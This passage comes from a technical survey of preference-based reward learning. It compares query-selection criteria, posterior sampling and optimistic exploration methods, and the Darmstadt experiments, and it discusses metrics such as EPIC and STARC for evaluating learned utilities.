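Information gain is the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior over w. Computed directly, it needs a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question. Mutual information is symmetric, however, so the learner can instead measure how much knowing w would reduce the uncertainty about the answer q:

information gain = H(q) − E_w[H(q | w)]

The term H(q) is the predictive entropy, the entropy of an answer with probability p̄. The other term, the expected conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew the weights. To estimate both, the program takes M samples of w and computes the probability of each answer under every sample. The information gain is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the M entropies. Bıyık and colleagues note that this takes about as much computation as volume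 removal.

Subtracting the expected conditional entropy from the predictive entropy separates ignorance from noise, as the variance formula does for neural utilities, but the result is in bits. For a pair of identical trajectories, both entropies are 1 bit, so the information gain is zero, the lowest possible value.

For the tray robot, we can evaluate the criteria with the Gaussian approximation to the posterior, which has mean (0.59, 0.59) and variances of 0.63 along (1, 1) and 0.33 along (1, −1). The last column gives the expected increase in utility from asking the question before the robot must decide whether to give up one unit of smoothness for one unit of speed.

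| Feature difference | Volume removal | Vote variance | Predictive entropy | Expected conditional entropy | Information gain | Value for the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| (3, −3) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| (1, 1) | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the top three rows the same score. Vote variance rules out the identical pair but would still give 0.25 to a difference of (0.01, −0.01), which is too small for anyone to judge. Information gain scores (3, −3) much higher than (1, −1) because the person will be surer of the larger difference, even though both concern the same trade-off and the learner is equally unable to predict either answer. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate this with a robot learning how fast to move. If it chooses questions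 that cut the range of possible speeds in half, it asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better.

They tested the idea with simulated users in four tasks, where learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal. They then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each criterion, in random order and without knowing which criterion each question came from. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005), and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions (p < 0.05). Volume removal is a flawed criterion, and the study with people included no random questions, so it doesn't show whether information gain beats choosing questions at random.

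Bıyık and colleagues also derive a stopping rule. If each question has a penalty in bits, the robot stops when no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. They argue that greedy selection comes close to the most informative sequence of questions, because information gain has diminishing returns. Their proof treats the questions as a fixed set, although each one depends on earlier answers. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, which shares an author, cites later work for the claim that no guarantee is known.

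### Learning only what changes behaviour

If the robot can show only the differences (1, −1) and (1, 1) and chooses by information gain, it shows (1, 1), which is expected to yield 0.13 bit, against 0.10 for (1, −1). That question is about the length of w. Whichever way the person answers, the posterior mean stays on the line w₁ = w₂, at about (0.73, 0.73) or (0.22, 0.22), so a robot that maximises expected utility carries the tray exactly as before. The answer would still improve its predictions of later answers, which matters for calibration.

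The generalised acquisition function addresses this by letting the designer say what counts as a relevant difference. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two utilities agree in the way that matters, for instance in how they rank trajectories. The learner then asks the question after which two draws from the posterior should agree most:

score = Σ_q E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

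where w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior. The products reweight these draws according to each possible answer, so the learner never has to sample from a hypothetical future posterior.

For the tray robot, let f be 1 if both utilities lead to the same choice about the trade and 0 otherwise. Two draws from the current posterior agree half the time. Asking about (1, 1) leaves the probability of agreement at 0.50, while asking about (1, −1) raises it to 0.54, so the ranking of the two questions reverses. Information gain is a special case of the formula only in a formal sense, because it requires an f that depends on the updated posterior and ignores w′.

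The 2024 experiments compare several choices of f with information gain. All the answers came from a program that agreed with the true utility about 95% of the time.

- In a synthetic task with 15 features, the learner asked about trajectories from one distribution and had to predict preferences in another.
- In a feeding task, it asked about one simulated robot arm and had to transfer the utility to a different arm.
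- In a text task, it asked about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and had to judge comments from a philosophy forum. The "preferences" were 50 random weightings of features such as readability and sentiment.

The new criteria beat information gain in all three tasks, and the paper reports improvements of up to 85%. Some of this advantage may come from knowing where the utility will be used rather than from ignoring irrelevant parameters, because the designer builds f from examples of the target domain, which information gain does not use. The experiments measured agreement between utilities but did not train policies on them, so they do not show how much better the resulting behaviour would be.

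An earlier criterion, maximum regret, is based more directly on behaviour. It selects two probable utilities for which acting on the wrong one would cause the greatest loss, and the person is shown the best trajectory for each. According to the 2024 paper, this finds the best trajectory faster than information gain does, but it requires solving a planning problem for every candidate utility.

### Acting on one sampled utility

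The robot can also use the spread of the posterior to choose what to do. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one utility from the posterior and follows the best policy for it until the next draw. The robot therefore follows each policy with roughly the probability that the policy is best.

The tray robot would make the trade in half its trials at first, and in 65% after one answer in favour of the trade. Two draws that differ only in length lead to the same trajectory, so the robot uses no trials to explore the overall scale of the utility. An entropy bonus, by contrast, makes the robot vary its actions by an amount that does not depend on what it has learned about the person.

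Thompson sampling also uses one sampled utility for a whole trajectory. Random actions almost never complete a manoeuvre that takes ten particular steps in a row, but if the result has high utility under that sample, a planner that knows the environment will carry out all ten steps in the first trial.

On a physical robot, this can be dangerous. Under the prior N(0, I), the weight on distance from bystanders is as likely to be negative as positive, so, without data on that feature, half of the sampled utilities reward the robot for moving closer to bystanders. The designer has to rule out such utilities in the prior or restrict what the robot may do.

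Novoseller and colleagues extend the method to comparisons. Their algorithm, dueling posterior sampling, learns the transition rule as well as the utility:

1. Draw a transition rule and a utility from their posteriors and compute the best policy for them. Do the same again with a second, independent draw.
2. Run both policies and ask the person which trajectory is better.
3. Update the posterior over the transition rule with the observed transitions, and the posterior over the utility with the answer.

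The same draws decide both which behaviour to try and which pair to show. While the posterior is wide, the two policies tend to differ, so comparing them is informative. As it narrows, both policies approach the best one and exploration gradually stops.

Novoseller and colleagues sum the regret of both policies in each round, which gives 2V* − V₁ − V₂, where V* is the value of the best policy and V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two that ran. They prove that the algorithm is asymptotically no-regret on average over the prior, meaning that the average regret per round tends to zero. To their knowledge, this was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. It covers a version that infers the utility by Bayesian linear regression in environments with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that the probability of an answer is a linear function of the utility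 difference. A line that matches Bradley-Terry at zero is accurate for small differences. At a difference of 1, the line gives a probability of 0.75 and Bradley-Terry gives 0.73. But the line reaches certainty at a difference of 2, where Bradley-Terry still predicts 12% errors.

### Optimistic planning

An optimistic planner adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of drawing at random. Zhu and colleagues recommend the opposite, a pessimistic rule, for fixed data. If the tray robot adds one standard deviation to each expected utility, trading smoothness for speed scores 0.81 instead of 0, and so does the reverse trade. Both trades then score higher than keeping its current behaviour, so the robot tries one of them.

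*UBP2* applies optimism to three quantities at once. It trains ensembles to predict the utility, the next state and the long-run value, and simulates possible plans. A plan of H steps scores

Σₜ γᵗ [ū + λᵤσᵤ + λ_dσ_d] + γᴴ [q̄ + λ_qσ_q]

where ū is the average predicted utility at a step and q̄ the average predicted value at the end of the plan. Each σ measures uncertainty, about the utility (σᵤ), the next state (σ_d) or the long-run value (σ_q), and the program tunes the λ weights during training. The robot executes only the first action of the best plan and then plans again. It also chooses its questions optimistically, preferring pairs with high predicted reward and an uncertain utility. Once it has used up its budget of questions, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

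The experiments cover ten simulated tasks from Meta-World, a set of manipulation problems for a robot arm, with answers computed from the true reward. The table gives the success rate averaged over a million training steps, so fast learning and good final behaviour both raise it. RUNE and MRN do not plan. RUNE is an earlier method that adds a bonus for disagreement between utility networks, and MRN trains its utility network partly on how well the critic performs.

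| Method | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1 |
| UBP2 without the utility bonus | 75.5 |
| UBP2 without the value bonus | 74.3 |
| UBP2 without the next-state bonus | 69.8 |
| UBP2 without optimistic questions | 69.3 |
| The same planner without any optimism | 62.6 |
| MRN | 61.6 |
| RUNE | 60.8 |

UBP2 had the highest score in nine of the ten tasks. Planning alone scored only slightly higher than the two methods that do not plan, so optimism accounts for most of the lead. The bonus for uncertainty about what the person wants contributed almost nothing to the choice of behaviour. Removing it lowered the average score by 0.6 points and raised success at opening a door from 70.7% to 84.5%. Uncertainty about how the environment works mattered more, as did the choice of questions. Each variant was run only five times, so small differences may be noise. The planning horizon was also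 tuned separately for each task.

*UBP2* also proves that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the maximum information gain of the models grows slowly enough and the error in the value estimates remains limited. The proof assumes well-calibrated Gaussian processes and a perfect planner, but the experiments use neural ensembles and an approximate planner. The paper acknowledges that the proof gives little insight into how errors in preference learning affect the result.

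### When posterior-guided exploration goes wrong

All these methods explore where the posterior is wide, so they stop exploring where it is wrongly narrow. With the ensemble of identical linear utilities in the tray example, vote variance is zero for every pair and sampling always produces the same behaviour, even though the three answers do not determine the trade-off.

A wrong choice model causes the same problem more slowly. After 10,000 answers, the learner that wrongly assumed summed reward was almost certain that coins had a negative value. Asking for a comparison between two equally long routes, only one of which passes a coin, would expose the mistake. But the learner expects this question to yield less than 0.0001 bit of information, so it will ask almost any other question first. Asking some questions at random protects against this, because selecting them randomly does not depend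 on the posterior being right.

Optimism has the opposite weakness of chasing uncertainty that more data cannot remove. Suppose one corridor is full of people who move unpredictably. If the bonus includes this randomness, the robot will keep returning to the corridor even after it has learned everything it can there. UBP2 uses a measure for the utility that separates ignorance from noise, but its bonuses for the next state and the value mix the two. The paper found this sufficient on Meta-World, but that is a weak test because the simulated physics contains little randomness. Choosing questions by predictive entropy has the same problem, because entropy is highest when the person would answer at random. With entropy-based questions, UBP2's success on the door-opening task fell to 0.1%.

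Choosing questions by information gain avoids those the person can only guess at, but only if the model of the person is right about what makes a question hard. Bradley-Terry assumes that difficulty depends only on the difference in utility. Katz and colleagues give an example from a driving simulator, where an information-gain question offers a choice between a car that repeatedly crashes into another vehicle and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. The pair is informative about the weights on collisions and lane-keeping, but neither option is realistic driving. Katz and colleagues therefore ask people to compare trajectories that are each optimal for some plausible utility.

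Bıyık and colleagues offer two partial remedies. The learner can use a cost term to favour pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. It can also accept "about equal" as an answer. In their model with a threshold of 1, a person facing two equally good trajectories gives this answer 46% of the time. In simulation, the option reduced wrong answers for both criteria and sped up learning with volume removal.

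### Chosen questions against random ones

The evidence that carefully chosen questions beat random ones is weaker than the theory suggests, especially for neural utilities. In the tests of PreferenceEKF, for example, choosing questions carefully made a sizeable difference only for the ensemble, and it helped no method when crowdsourced annotators gave the answers.

*LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several people with different priorities, compared asking about random pairs of clips with asking about the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger. Choosing the most uncertain pairs brought a modest gain, but random pairs achieved most of the attainable return without any uncertainty estimates. Clip length mattered more than which clips the learner chose.

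For language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that random selection is hard to outperform in online direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on comparisons of its own responses. The paper tests a method that filters prompts by the model's uncertainty and then filters pairs of responses by the difference in their rewards, with the same budget as random selection. It suggests that this selection may add little because the current model's responses are already varied and relevant.

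Other results depend on the number of questions asked. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between assistant responses, adding 50 comparisons at a time and averaging over 50 runs. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the questions whose answers are least predictable, started slowly and caught up later. D-optimal design, which favours feature differences that past questions have covered poorly, did well early but then stalled. The paper's own method combines the two criteria and did best throughout.

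Information gain combines them as well. For a narrow posterior it is approximately

½ p(1 − p) · Var(w·Δ)

in nats, where p is the predicted probability of one answer. The factor p(1 − p) is what uncertainty sampling looks at. It is unreliable early on, when the estimate behind p is poor. The variance is large for directions that the data have not covered, but a learner that uses it alone will go on to ask questions whose answers are already obvious.

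Adding 50 comparisons at once can be wasteful, because the highest-scoring questions under any criterion tend to be nearly identical, so one answer makes the others redundant (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021). Their software library for these methods, *APReL*, therefore starts from a larger set of high-scoring questions and picks a varied batch, for example by repeatedly finding the two most similar questions and dropping the one with the lower score.

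The number of unknown weights probably explains part of the mixed record. With 700 features and 40 questions, nearly every random pair tests a direction that earlier answers gave no information about, so a selection rule can improve little on random choice. Random questions soon become redundant when there are only two features, and a good rule can then save much of the person's time. Posterior sampling is also most accurate with few weights, so the selection criteria use better estimates in the problems where choosing questions well matters most.

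## The Darmstadt experiments: a linear program against Bayesian estimates

In 2016, Wirth and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt published an early direct test of a point estimate against a posterior. They ran the whole four-step cycle with three versions of step 1: the linear program, the most likely posterior sample, and the mean of the samples. In his 2017 thesis, Wirth left out the linear program and tested how the choice of questions, exploration, and errors in the answers affect learning.

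### The 2016 design

All three versions used AC-REPS, which limits how much the policy changes at each update. In each iteration, the learner generated ten trajectories and received one comparison, or two in the first iteration. A program answered in place of a person and always chose the trajectory with the higher total reward. The learner had no access to the rewards. Wirth and colleagues ran each method 10 times on the acrobot task and 20 times on every other task.

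They tuned the AC-REPS bound, the prior variance and the slope m by hand. The linear program has no prior variance or slope, so the tuning probably favoured the Bayesian versions.

The answers contained no random errors, but they did not quite fit the learner's model. The program that gave the answers added up rewards without discounting, while the learner's feature sums used γ = 0.98. In those sums, the last step of a 60-step trajectory counts 0.30 times as much as the first, and the last step of a 300-step trajectory 0.002 times as much. If two trajectories visit nearly the same states in a different order, the learner can therefore rank them wrongly even with the true weights. This may have hurt the Bayesian versions more, because the expected number of mistakes in the whole dataset under their likelihood is at most 0.5.

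### Results on the four tasks

The grid world has 25 squares. One corner has a reward of 1, and the reward halves with each step away from that corner, down to 1/256. In the bicycle task the robot has to stay upright, and in the swing-up task it has to raise a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The acrobot has to swing its tip above a line in as few steps as possible.

| Task | Features | Steps per trajectory | Iterations | Result |
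|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 25 | 300 | 25 | Linear program ahead of both Bayesian versions |
| Bicycle | 400 | 50 | 25 | Linear program and mean nearly level, most likely sample behind |
| Swing-up | 700 | 60 | 40 | Linear program levelled off first, most likely sample did best later, mean was worst |
| Acrobot | 300 | up to 500 | 15 | Linear program reached a median return of −211.3; no Bayesian run |

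Wirth and colleagues plot medians and quartiles but do not test whether the differences could be due to chance. They are also slightly inconsistent about the bicycle task, calling the linear program and the mean nearly equal in one place and saying that the mean did better in another.

They explain the grid-world result by suggesting that an exact solution to an approximate problem can be better than a sampled solution to a more accurate one. They did not vary the number of samples to test this. With only 25 weights, averaging 100,000 samples should give a fairly accurate mean, so sampling error explains the most likely sample's result more convincingly than the mean's.

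Another possible explanation is that the linear program exaggerates small differences. Suppose the preferred trajectory spends 40 more steps in state A than the rejected one, one more step in state B and 41 fewer in state C. Ignoring discounting, the linear program gives A and B a weight of 1 and C a weight of −1. The posterior mean is proportional to the feature difference, so B gets only a fortieth of the weight of A. A robot that has just reached a seemingly good state for the first time will therefore have a stronger incentive to return to it under the linear program. This speeds up learning if the state is good, but misleads the robot if the state appeared in the preferred trajectory by accident.

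In the swing-up task, the linear program was the fastest to reach a return of about −1,900, where all three versions got stuck for a while. The version using the most likely sample then improved fastest, perhaps more because of exploration than better inference. Each time the learner draws new samples, the most likely sample's random values in the undetermined directions change. This sends the robot towards different states, much as Thompson sampling does, while using the posterior mean doesn't have this effect.

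Every run collected its own trajectories and comparisons, so the experiment cannot show whether a method finished ahead because it made better use of its data or because its estimates led the robot to more useful data.

In the acrobot task, Wirth and colleagues tested only the linear program, for lack of time. They compared it with an earlier method from their group, every-visit preference Monte Carlo, which *EPMC* (2013) introduced. That method scored −385.2 in the same setup. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, so the typical policy needed about 211 steps with the linear program instead of 385. The new method also used a different kind of policy, a Gaussian process, and Wirth acknowledges that this probably accounts for part of the improvement. The result is therefore weak evidence about the linear program and doesn't test Bayesian inference.

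The linear program took less than 0.1 seconds per estimate. The sampler took 80 to 90 seconds in the grid world and 100 to 150 seconds in the other tasks. This difference had only a limited effect on total running time, because fitting the Gaussian process took most of that time. In the thesis, where the sampler was equally slow, an iteration took up to 30 minutes.

### Programming by Feedback as a baseline

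Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues had already used a posterior both to infer the utility and to direct exploration in *Programming by Feedback* (2014). They start with a uniform distribution over weight vectors of a fixed length and update it with the integrated piecewise likelihood. This likelihood assumes that the person never errs when the utility difference exceeds some threshold. The learner knows only that the threshold lies between 0 and M. With M = 1, a person picks the better trajectory with probability 0.80 when the difference is 0.25, and always picks it when the difference is 1.

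The learner then searches for the behaviour with the highest expected utility of selection when compared with the best one so far. This requires predicting what a policy will do. In the grid world, Akrour and colleagues estimated the transition rule from 1,000 random transitions, and for the bicycle they used a simulator. Their method needed about 30 comparisons in the grid world, 15 for the bicycle, and two to balance a pole on a cart. They also trained a small humanoid robot to reach a target pose, which took about 10 comparisons with 13 states and 24 with 20 states.

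In the grid world, the linear program with AC-REPS did better than Programming by Feedback, although it explored only through random actions. Wirth and colleagues concluded that complex directed exploration might be unnecessary, as long as the learner can efficiently control the balance between exploring and exploiting.

The grid-world result only weakly supports this conclusion. The two methods differ in their estimator, policy algorithm and exploration, and any of these could explain the lead. All the grid-world runs that Akrour and colleagues published also use a simulated person who makes mistakes, while the answers in the 2016 study were always correct. Wirth and colleagues do not say whether they obtained new results for Programming by Feedback with error-free answers. If they used the published results, their own method had the easier task.

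The comparison also doesn't account for the number of steps the robot took. AC-REPS used ten trajectories of 300 steps per iteration, or 75,000 steps over 25 iterations. Programming by Feedback shows one new trajectory per comparison, so 25 comparisons require about 7,500 steps, plus the 1,000 transitions for its model. Directed exploration may therefore still be worthwhile when trials on a physical robot are expensive.

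### Which questions to ask

The thesis tests the role of exploration more directly. Wirth replaced the combined likelihood from 2016 with a plain logistic one and ran each setting 30 times. He fixed the slope and the prior variance in advance with little tuning. This removed part of the earlier hand-tuning, but he still tuned the AC-REPS bound by hand.

He compared four rules for choosing a question. Each rule pairs the best trajectory so far with another recorded trajectory. After 40 iterations of ten trajectories, this leaves about 400 candidate pairs instead of about 80,000.

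- Expected improvement, in a simpler form than usual, picks the trajectory with the highest expected utility.
- Query by disagreement picks the trajectory with the highest vote variance against the current best, counting posterior samples as votes.
- Expected utility of selection is also the rule in Programming by Feedback.
- Expected belief change picks the question whose answer should change the posterior most, measured by the KL divergence between the old posterior and the new one.

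Expected belief change is close to information gain, which compares the same two distributions in the opposite order. To save time, Wirth approximated the new posterior by reweighting the existing samples. This approximation can be inaccurate when an answer changes the posterior a lot.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Bicycle | All four rules nearly identical; about five comparisons were usually enough |
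| Acrobot | Disagreement and expected utility of selection slightly behind, but not significantly |
| Grid world | Expected utility of selection and belief change clearly ahead, though the former converged poorly in some runs |
| Swing-up | All four quickly reached about −2,000; only disagreement and belief change soon got past it |

Wirth recommends expected belief change, the only rule that did well in all four tasks. Expected improvement and expected utility of selection favour trajectories that already look good, so they can keep confirming the current estimate. But the tests did not include randomly chosen questions, so we can't tell how much better any of the rules is than random choice.

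These results also cast doubt on the 2016 comparison of estimators. In that study the learner selected new trajectories by their expected utility, a rule that the thesis calls expected improvement and that ignores the posterior's spread. The posterior mean did worst in the swing-up task under this rule, but it might have done better if the learner had used the spread to choose its questions.

### Uncertainty bonuses and the policy bound

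Wirth also used the posterior to direct the robot's behaviour. His upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds a bonus to the utility of states whose value is uncertain:

u(s) = w̄·φ(s) + c √(φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s))

Here w̄ is the posterior mean, Σ is the posterior covariance, and c sets the size of the bonus. AC-REPS optimises this utility instead of the mean.

In the grid world, the bonus sped up learning and helped the least successful runs, some of which settled on a suboptimal policy without it. In the swing-up task, it made learning only slightly faster. Wirth compared a tuned value of c with no bonus, which somewhat favours the bonus. Still, the improvement in the grid world is evidence against the 2016 conclusion, because that was the task in which undirected exploration had beaten Programming by Feedback.

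The bonus is only a rough measure of what the learner could find out, because it overstates the uncertainty of trajectories that pass through many different states. If a trajectory passes through 60 states with independent weights, each with a standard deviation of 1, the bonuses add up to 60c. The standard deviation of the trajectory's utility is only √60, or about 7.7, because errors in the individual weights partly cancel.

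Wirth's tests of the AC-REPS bound ε, described earlier, varied ε without changing the estimator, which the 2016 study had not done. The number of policies that the algorithm went back before each update helps explain the results. In the swing-up task, the averages were as follows:

| ε | Mean number of policies back | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 2.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.02 |
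| 0.35 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.46 |

Wirth suggests that tight and loose bounds cause different problems. With a tight bound, the utility estimate changes only after many small updates, and the algorithm then goes back a long way at once. With a loose bound, a single update can produce very different trajectories, so the algorithm makes smaller corrections more often.

These tests show that the size of the policy update affects learning from comparisons. Every run used AC-REPS, so we can't conclude that a relative-entropy bound is better than an entropy bonus. Wirth also did not vary ε and c together, so we don't know whether a well-chosen bound makes the uncertainty bonus unnecessary.

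### Noisy answers

A posterior should be most useful when answers are unreliable, but the 2016 study left noisy answers to future work. In the thesis, Wirth added normally distributed noise to the rewards in the swing-up task before the program compared the trajectories. He used standard deviations of 7.5, 10, 15 and 20. Small amounts of noise had little effect. At a standard deviation of 20, the algorithm still converged but needed substantially more comparisons.

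The thesis does not specify whether the program added noise once to each trajectory's total reward or at each of the 60 steps, which affects how demanding the test was. Suppose two trajectories differ by 100 in total reward and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The program would pick the worse trajectory about once in 5,000 comparisons if it added noise once to each total, but about a third of the time if it added noise at each step. The thesis does not report the proportion of wrong answers for this task.

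Wirth also rebuilt the bicycle task of Akrour and colleagues, including a simulated person who is more likely to err when two trajectories are close in quality. With the uncertainty bonus and expected belief change, his algorithm beat Programming by Feedback in the median and the upper quartile. But in the lower quartile, his algorithm had trouble converging, unlike Programming by Feedback.

He attributes this to the exploration method. Random variation around one policy produces similar trajectories that are hard to tell apart, whereas directed exploration can produce very different ones. Consistent with this, he counted more wrong answers with his own method. He adds that the results for Programming by Feedback may be less exact because they rest on only 10 runs, although Akrour and colleagues report 21. If his explanation is right, directed exploration also makes the person's answers more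 reliable, a benefit that could not show up in the error-free experiments of 2016.

Akrour and colleagues found a related effect in the grid world. When their learner assumed that the simulated person was less reliable than it was, the person made more mistakes. The researchers explain that a learner that underestimates the reliability of the answers improves slowly and keeps showing poor trajectories, which are harder to compare. The likelihood normally affects only what the learner concludes from its data, but over several rounds it also affected the data themselves.

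An earlier chapter of the thesis has evidence from real people. Wirth turned experts' written assessments in recorded chess games into comparisons, and used these to learn the 16 weights of a chess program's evaluation function. The experts' preferences agreed with those of the program's original hand-tuned function in 61% to 69% of cases when the experts had given neighbouring ratings, and in 83% when the ratings were at opposite ends of the scale. This fits the assumption that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, although the hand-tuned function is an imperfect standard.

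Wirth then fitted the weights with the hinge loss, which ranking SVMs use, and with the logistic loss. In a tournament with 200 games per pairing, the program with the logistic weights played substantially better, but still not as well as the original. When he removed every expert comparison that contradicted the original function, the choice of loss made little difference, and both losses recovered the original's playing strength even with a random 10% of the remaining data.

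The same could be true of the linear program, which, like the hinge loss, penalises a violation in proportion to its size. A few badly violated comparisons can then outweigh many satisfied ones. But neither study compares the linear program with a Bayesian estimate on noisy answers. The chess experiment compares two point estimates, and the noisy tests in the thesis use only the posterior.

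## What a fair comparison requires

The Darmstadt studies cannot show why one estimator did better than another, because each estimator collected its own data and nobody tested a penalised point estimate. A fairer experiment would hold the data fixed in one part and vary the exploration in another. It would also measure the outcome in several ways, because one estimator can predict a person's answers better than another and still lead to worse behaviour.

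### Predicting held-out answers

Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the learned utility is higher for the trajectory the person chose. Suppose the tray robot can take one of four routes, and a person who never errs compares all six pairs. Two learned utilities, X and Y, each rank five of the six pairs correctly.

| | Route a | Route b | Route c | Route d | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood | EPIC distance | Loss from taking the top-ranked route |
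|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 100% | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 3.9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 83% | −0.20 | 0.26 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 83% | −0.32 | 0.24 | 0 |

X ranks route b just above route a, so a robot that optimises X takes b and loses 2 units of true utility. Y swaps the two worst routes, which the robot would avoid anyway. X and Y have equal accuracy because accuracy counts every pair the same.

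X has a better log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each answer, because it assigns nearly even probabilities to the pair it gets wrong, while Y gives its wrong answer a fairly high probability. Log-likelihood also depends on the scale of the utility. Doubling the true utility would raise its log-likelihood from −0.16 to −0.05 without changing the best route. Researchers can remove this effect by fitting one scale factor for each estimator on a separate set of comparisons. If an estimator's lead disappears after rescaling, it had found a better scale but not a better direction.

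To measure calibration error, we group the predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and average the gaps between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. This detects overconfidence, but a model can have a low error even if its predictions are uninformative. For example, if the two trajectories appear in random order, a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Small test sets also inflate the measured error. With 100 answers spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about 0.1 by chance.

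Noise in the answers limits all three measures. If a person picks the better trajectory 80% of the time, even the true utility predicts only about 80% of their answers correctly. In a simulation, researchers can report the true utility's score alongside the others to show how much room for improvement remains.

A good score also applies only to the kind of trajectories in the test set. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward functions for simple grid worlds directly on the true reward. One closely matched the true reward on transitions from its training environment but gave very different values in altered environments. In one altered grid world the policy was still good, but in another the learned reward would have drawn the agent to an object that destroyed the goal. Test sets should include trajectories from policies trained on the learned utilities, since those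 policies visit the states where errors matter most.

### Distances between utilities

When the true utility is known, we can compare the learned one with it directly, but comparing their weights is a poor way to do this. The weight vectors (3, 2) and (2, 3) from the tray example have a cosine similarity of 0.92 but imply opposite choices. Weights can also differ without affecting the best policy, as when two vectors differ only in length.

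Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such irrelevant differences. One of them is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Shaping never changes the best policy, and the function v that Cao and colleagues found to be undetermined is an example of it. EPIC first converts each reward function R into a standard form C(R) without shaping, and then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms:

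C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]
D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The four-route example involves a single decision, so its EPIC distance depends only on the correlation between the utilities. X and Y are almost equally far from the truth by this measure, although only X leads to the wrong route.

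Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough EPIC distance guarantees low regret, but their bound on regret is loose. It is proportional to K, a factor that measures how poorly the sampled transitions cover those of the best policies. With ten states, three actions and uniform sampling, K can be as high as 300. An EPIC distance of 0.01 would still allow a regret 48 times the return from earning a typical reward at every step.

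In practice the distance was more informative. In a maze task, a reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.06 to 0.10 from the true reward, depending on which transitions Gleave and colleagues sampled. Policies trained on it scored −5.57 on average, against −5.19 for the true reward. They also built a reward, Mirage, that was correct except near one remote state, where it was far too high. Its distance was 0.017 on transitions from random behaviour and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, yet policies trained on it scored −30.4. The problem was visible only on transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, where the distance was 0.40.

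*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's standard form evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. It proposes a distance, DARD, that uses the transition rule to choose the next states. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) examines the related problem of comparing rewards when the data contain few of the possible transitions.

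*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also ignore differences that average out over the possible next states. It proves that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, up to constant factors. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance.

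Estimating a STARC distance is harder in a continuous task. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, which should be 0, and a distance of 1.71 between a reward and its exact negative, which should be 2 in this version of STARC. The noise seems to pull every estimate towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards, rather than always adding to the distance as they suggest. If so, it would make estimators look more alike than they are.

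All these distances ignore scale, so two estimates at distance zero can still lead to different behaviour under a fixed entropy bonus.

### Regret and retraining

Regret measures behaviour directly. To compare tasks, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, use the ratio

(return with true reward − return with learned reward) / (return with true reward − return of a random policy)

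where all the returns are true returns. A ratio of 0 means the learned reward is as useful as the true one, and 1 means the policy is no better than random. *B-Pref* instead divides the return from preference learning by the return from training on the true reward. That works only when returns are positive. In the maze above, −5.57 divided by −5.19 is 1.07, which makes the worse policy look better.

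Bewley and colleagues found that a model can predict preferences more accurately than another and still produce worse behaviour. They compared neural networks with decision trees on three simulated flying tasks. On two of them, the trees predicted the direction of the preferences more accurately, but their median regret ratios were higher, at 0.12 and 0.05, compared with 0.00 and 0.01 for the networks.

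Regret has two weaknesses as a measure of a utility estimate. A good utility can score badly because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to optimise it. Regret can also be low for a bad utility if its errors do not matter in the test environment. For example, if a person prefers state A to B and B to C, a utility that ranks them A, C, B still sends the robot to A. If A becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the worst option. Testing in an altered environment can reveal such errors.

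Most studies report the return of the policy that learned alongside the utility. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, 2023) instead froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they trained the original policy for 1 to 8 million steps with the same number of comparisons. More steps improved the original policy but made the retrained policies worse. The likely reason is that the better policy produced mostly good trajectories, so the reward network learned little about the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with.

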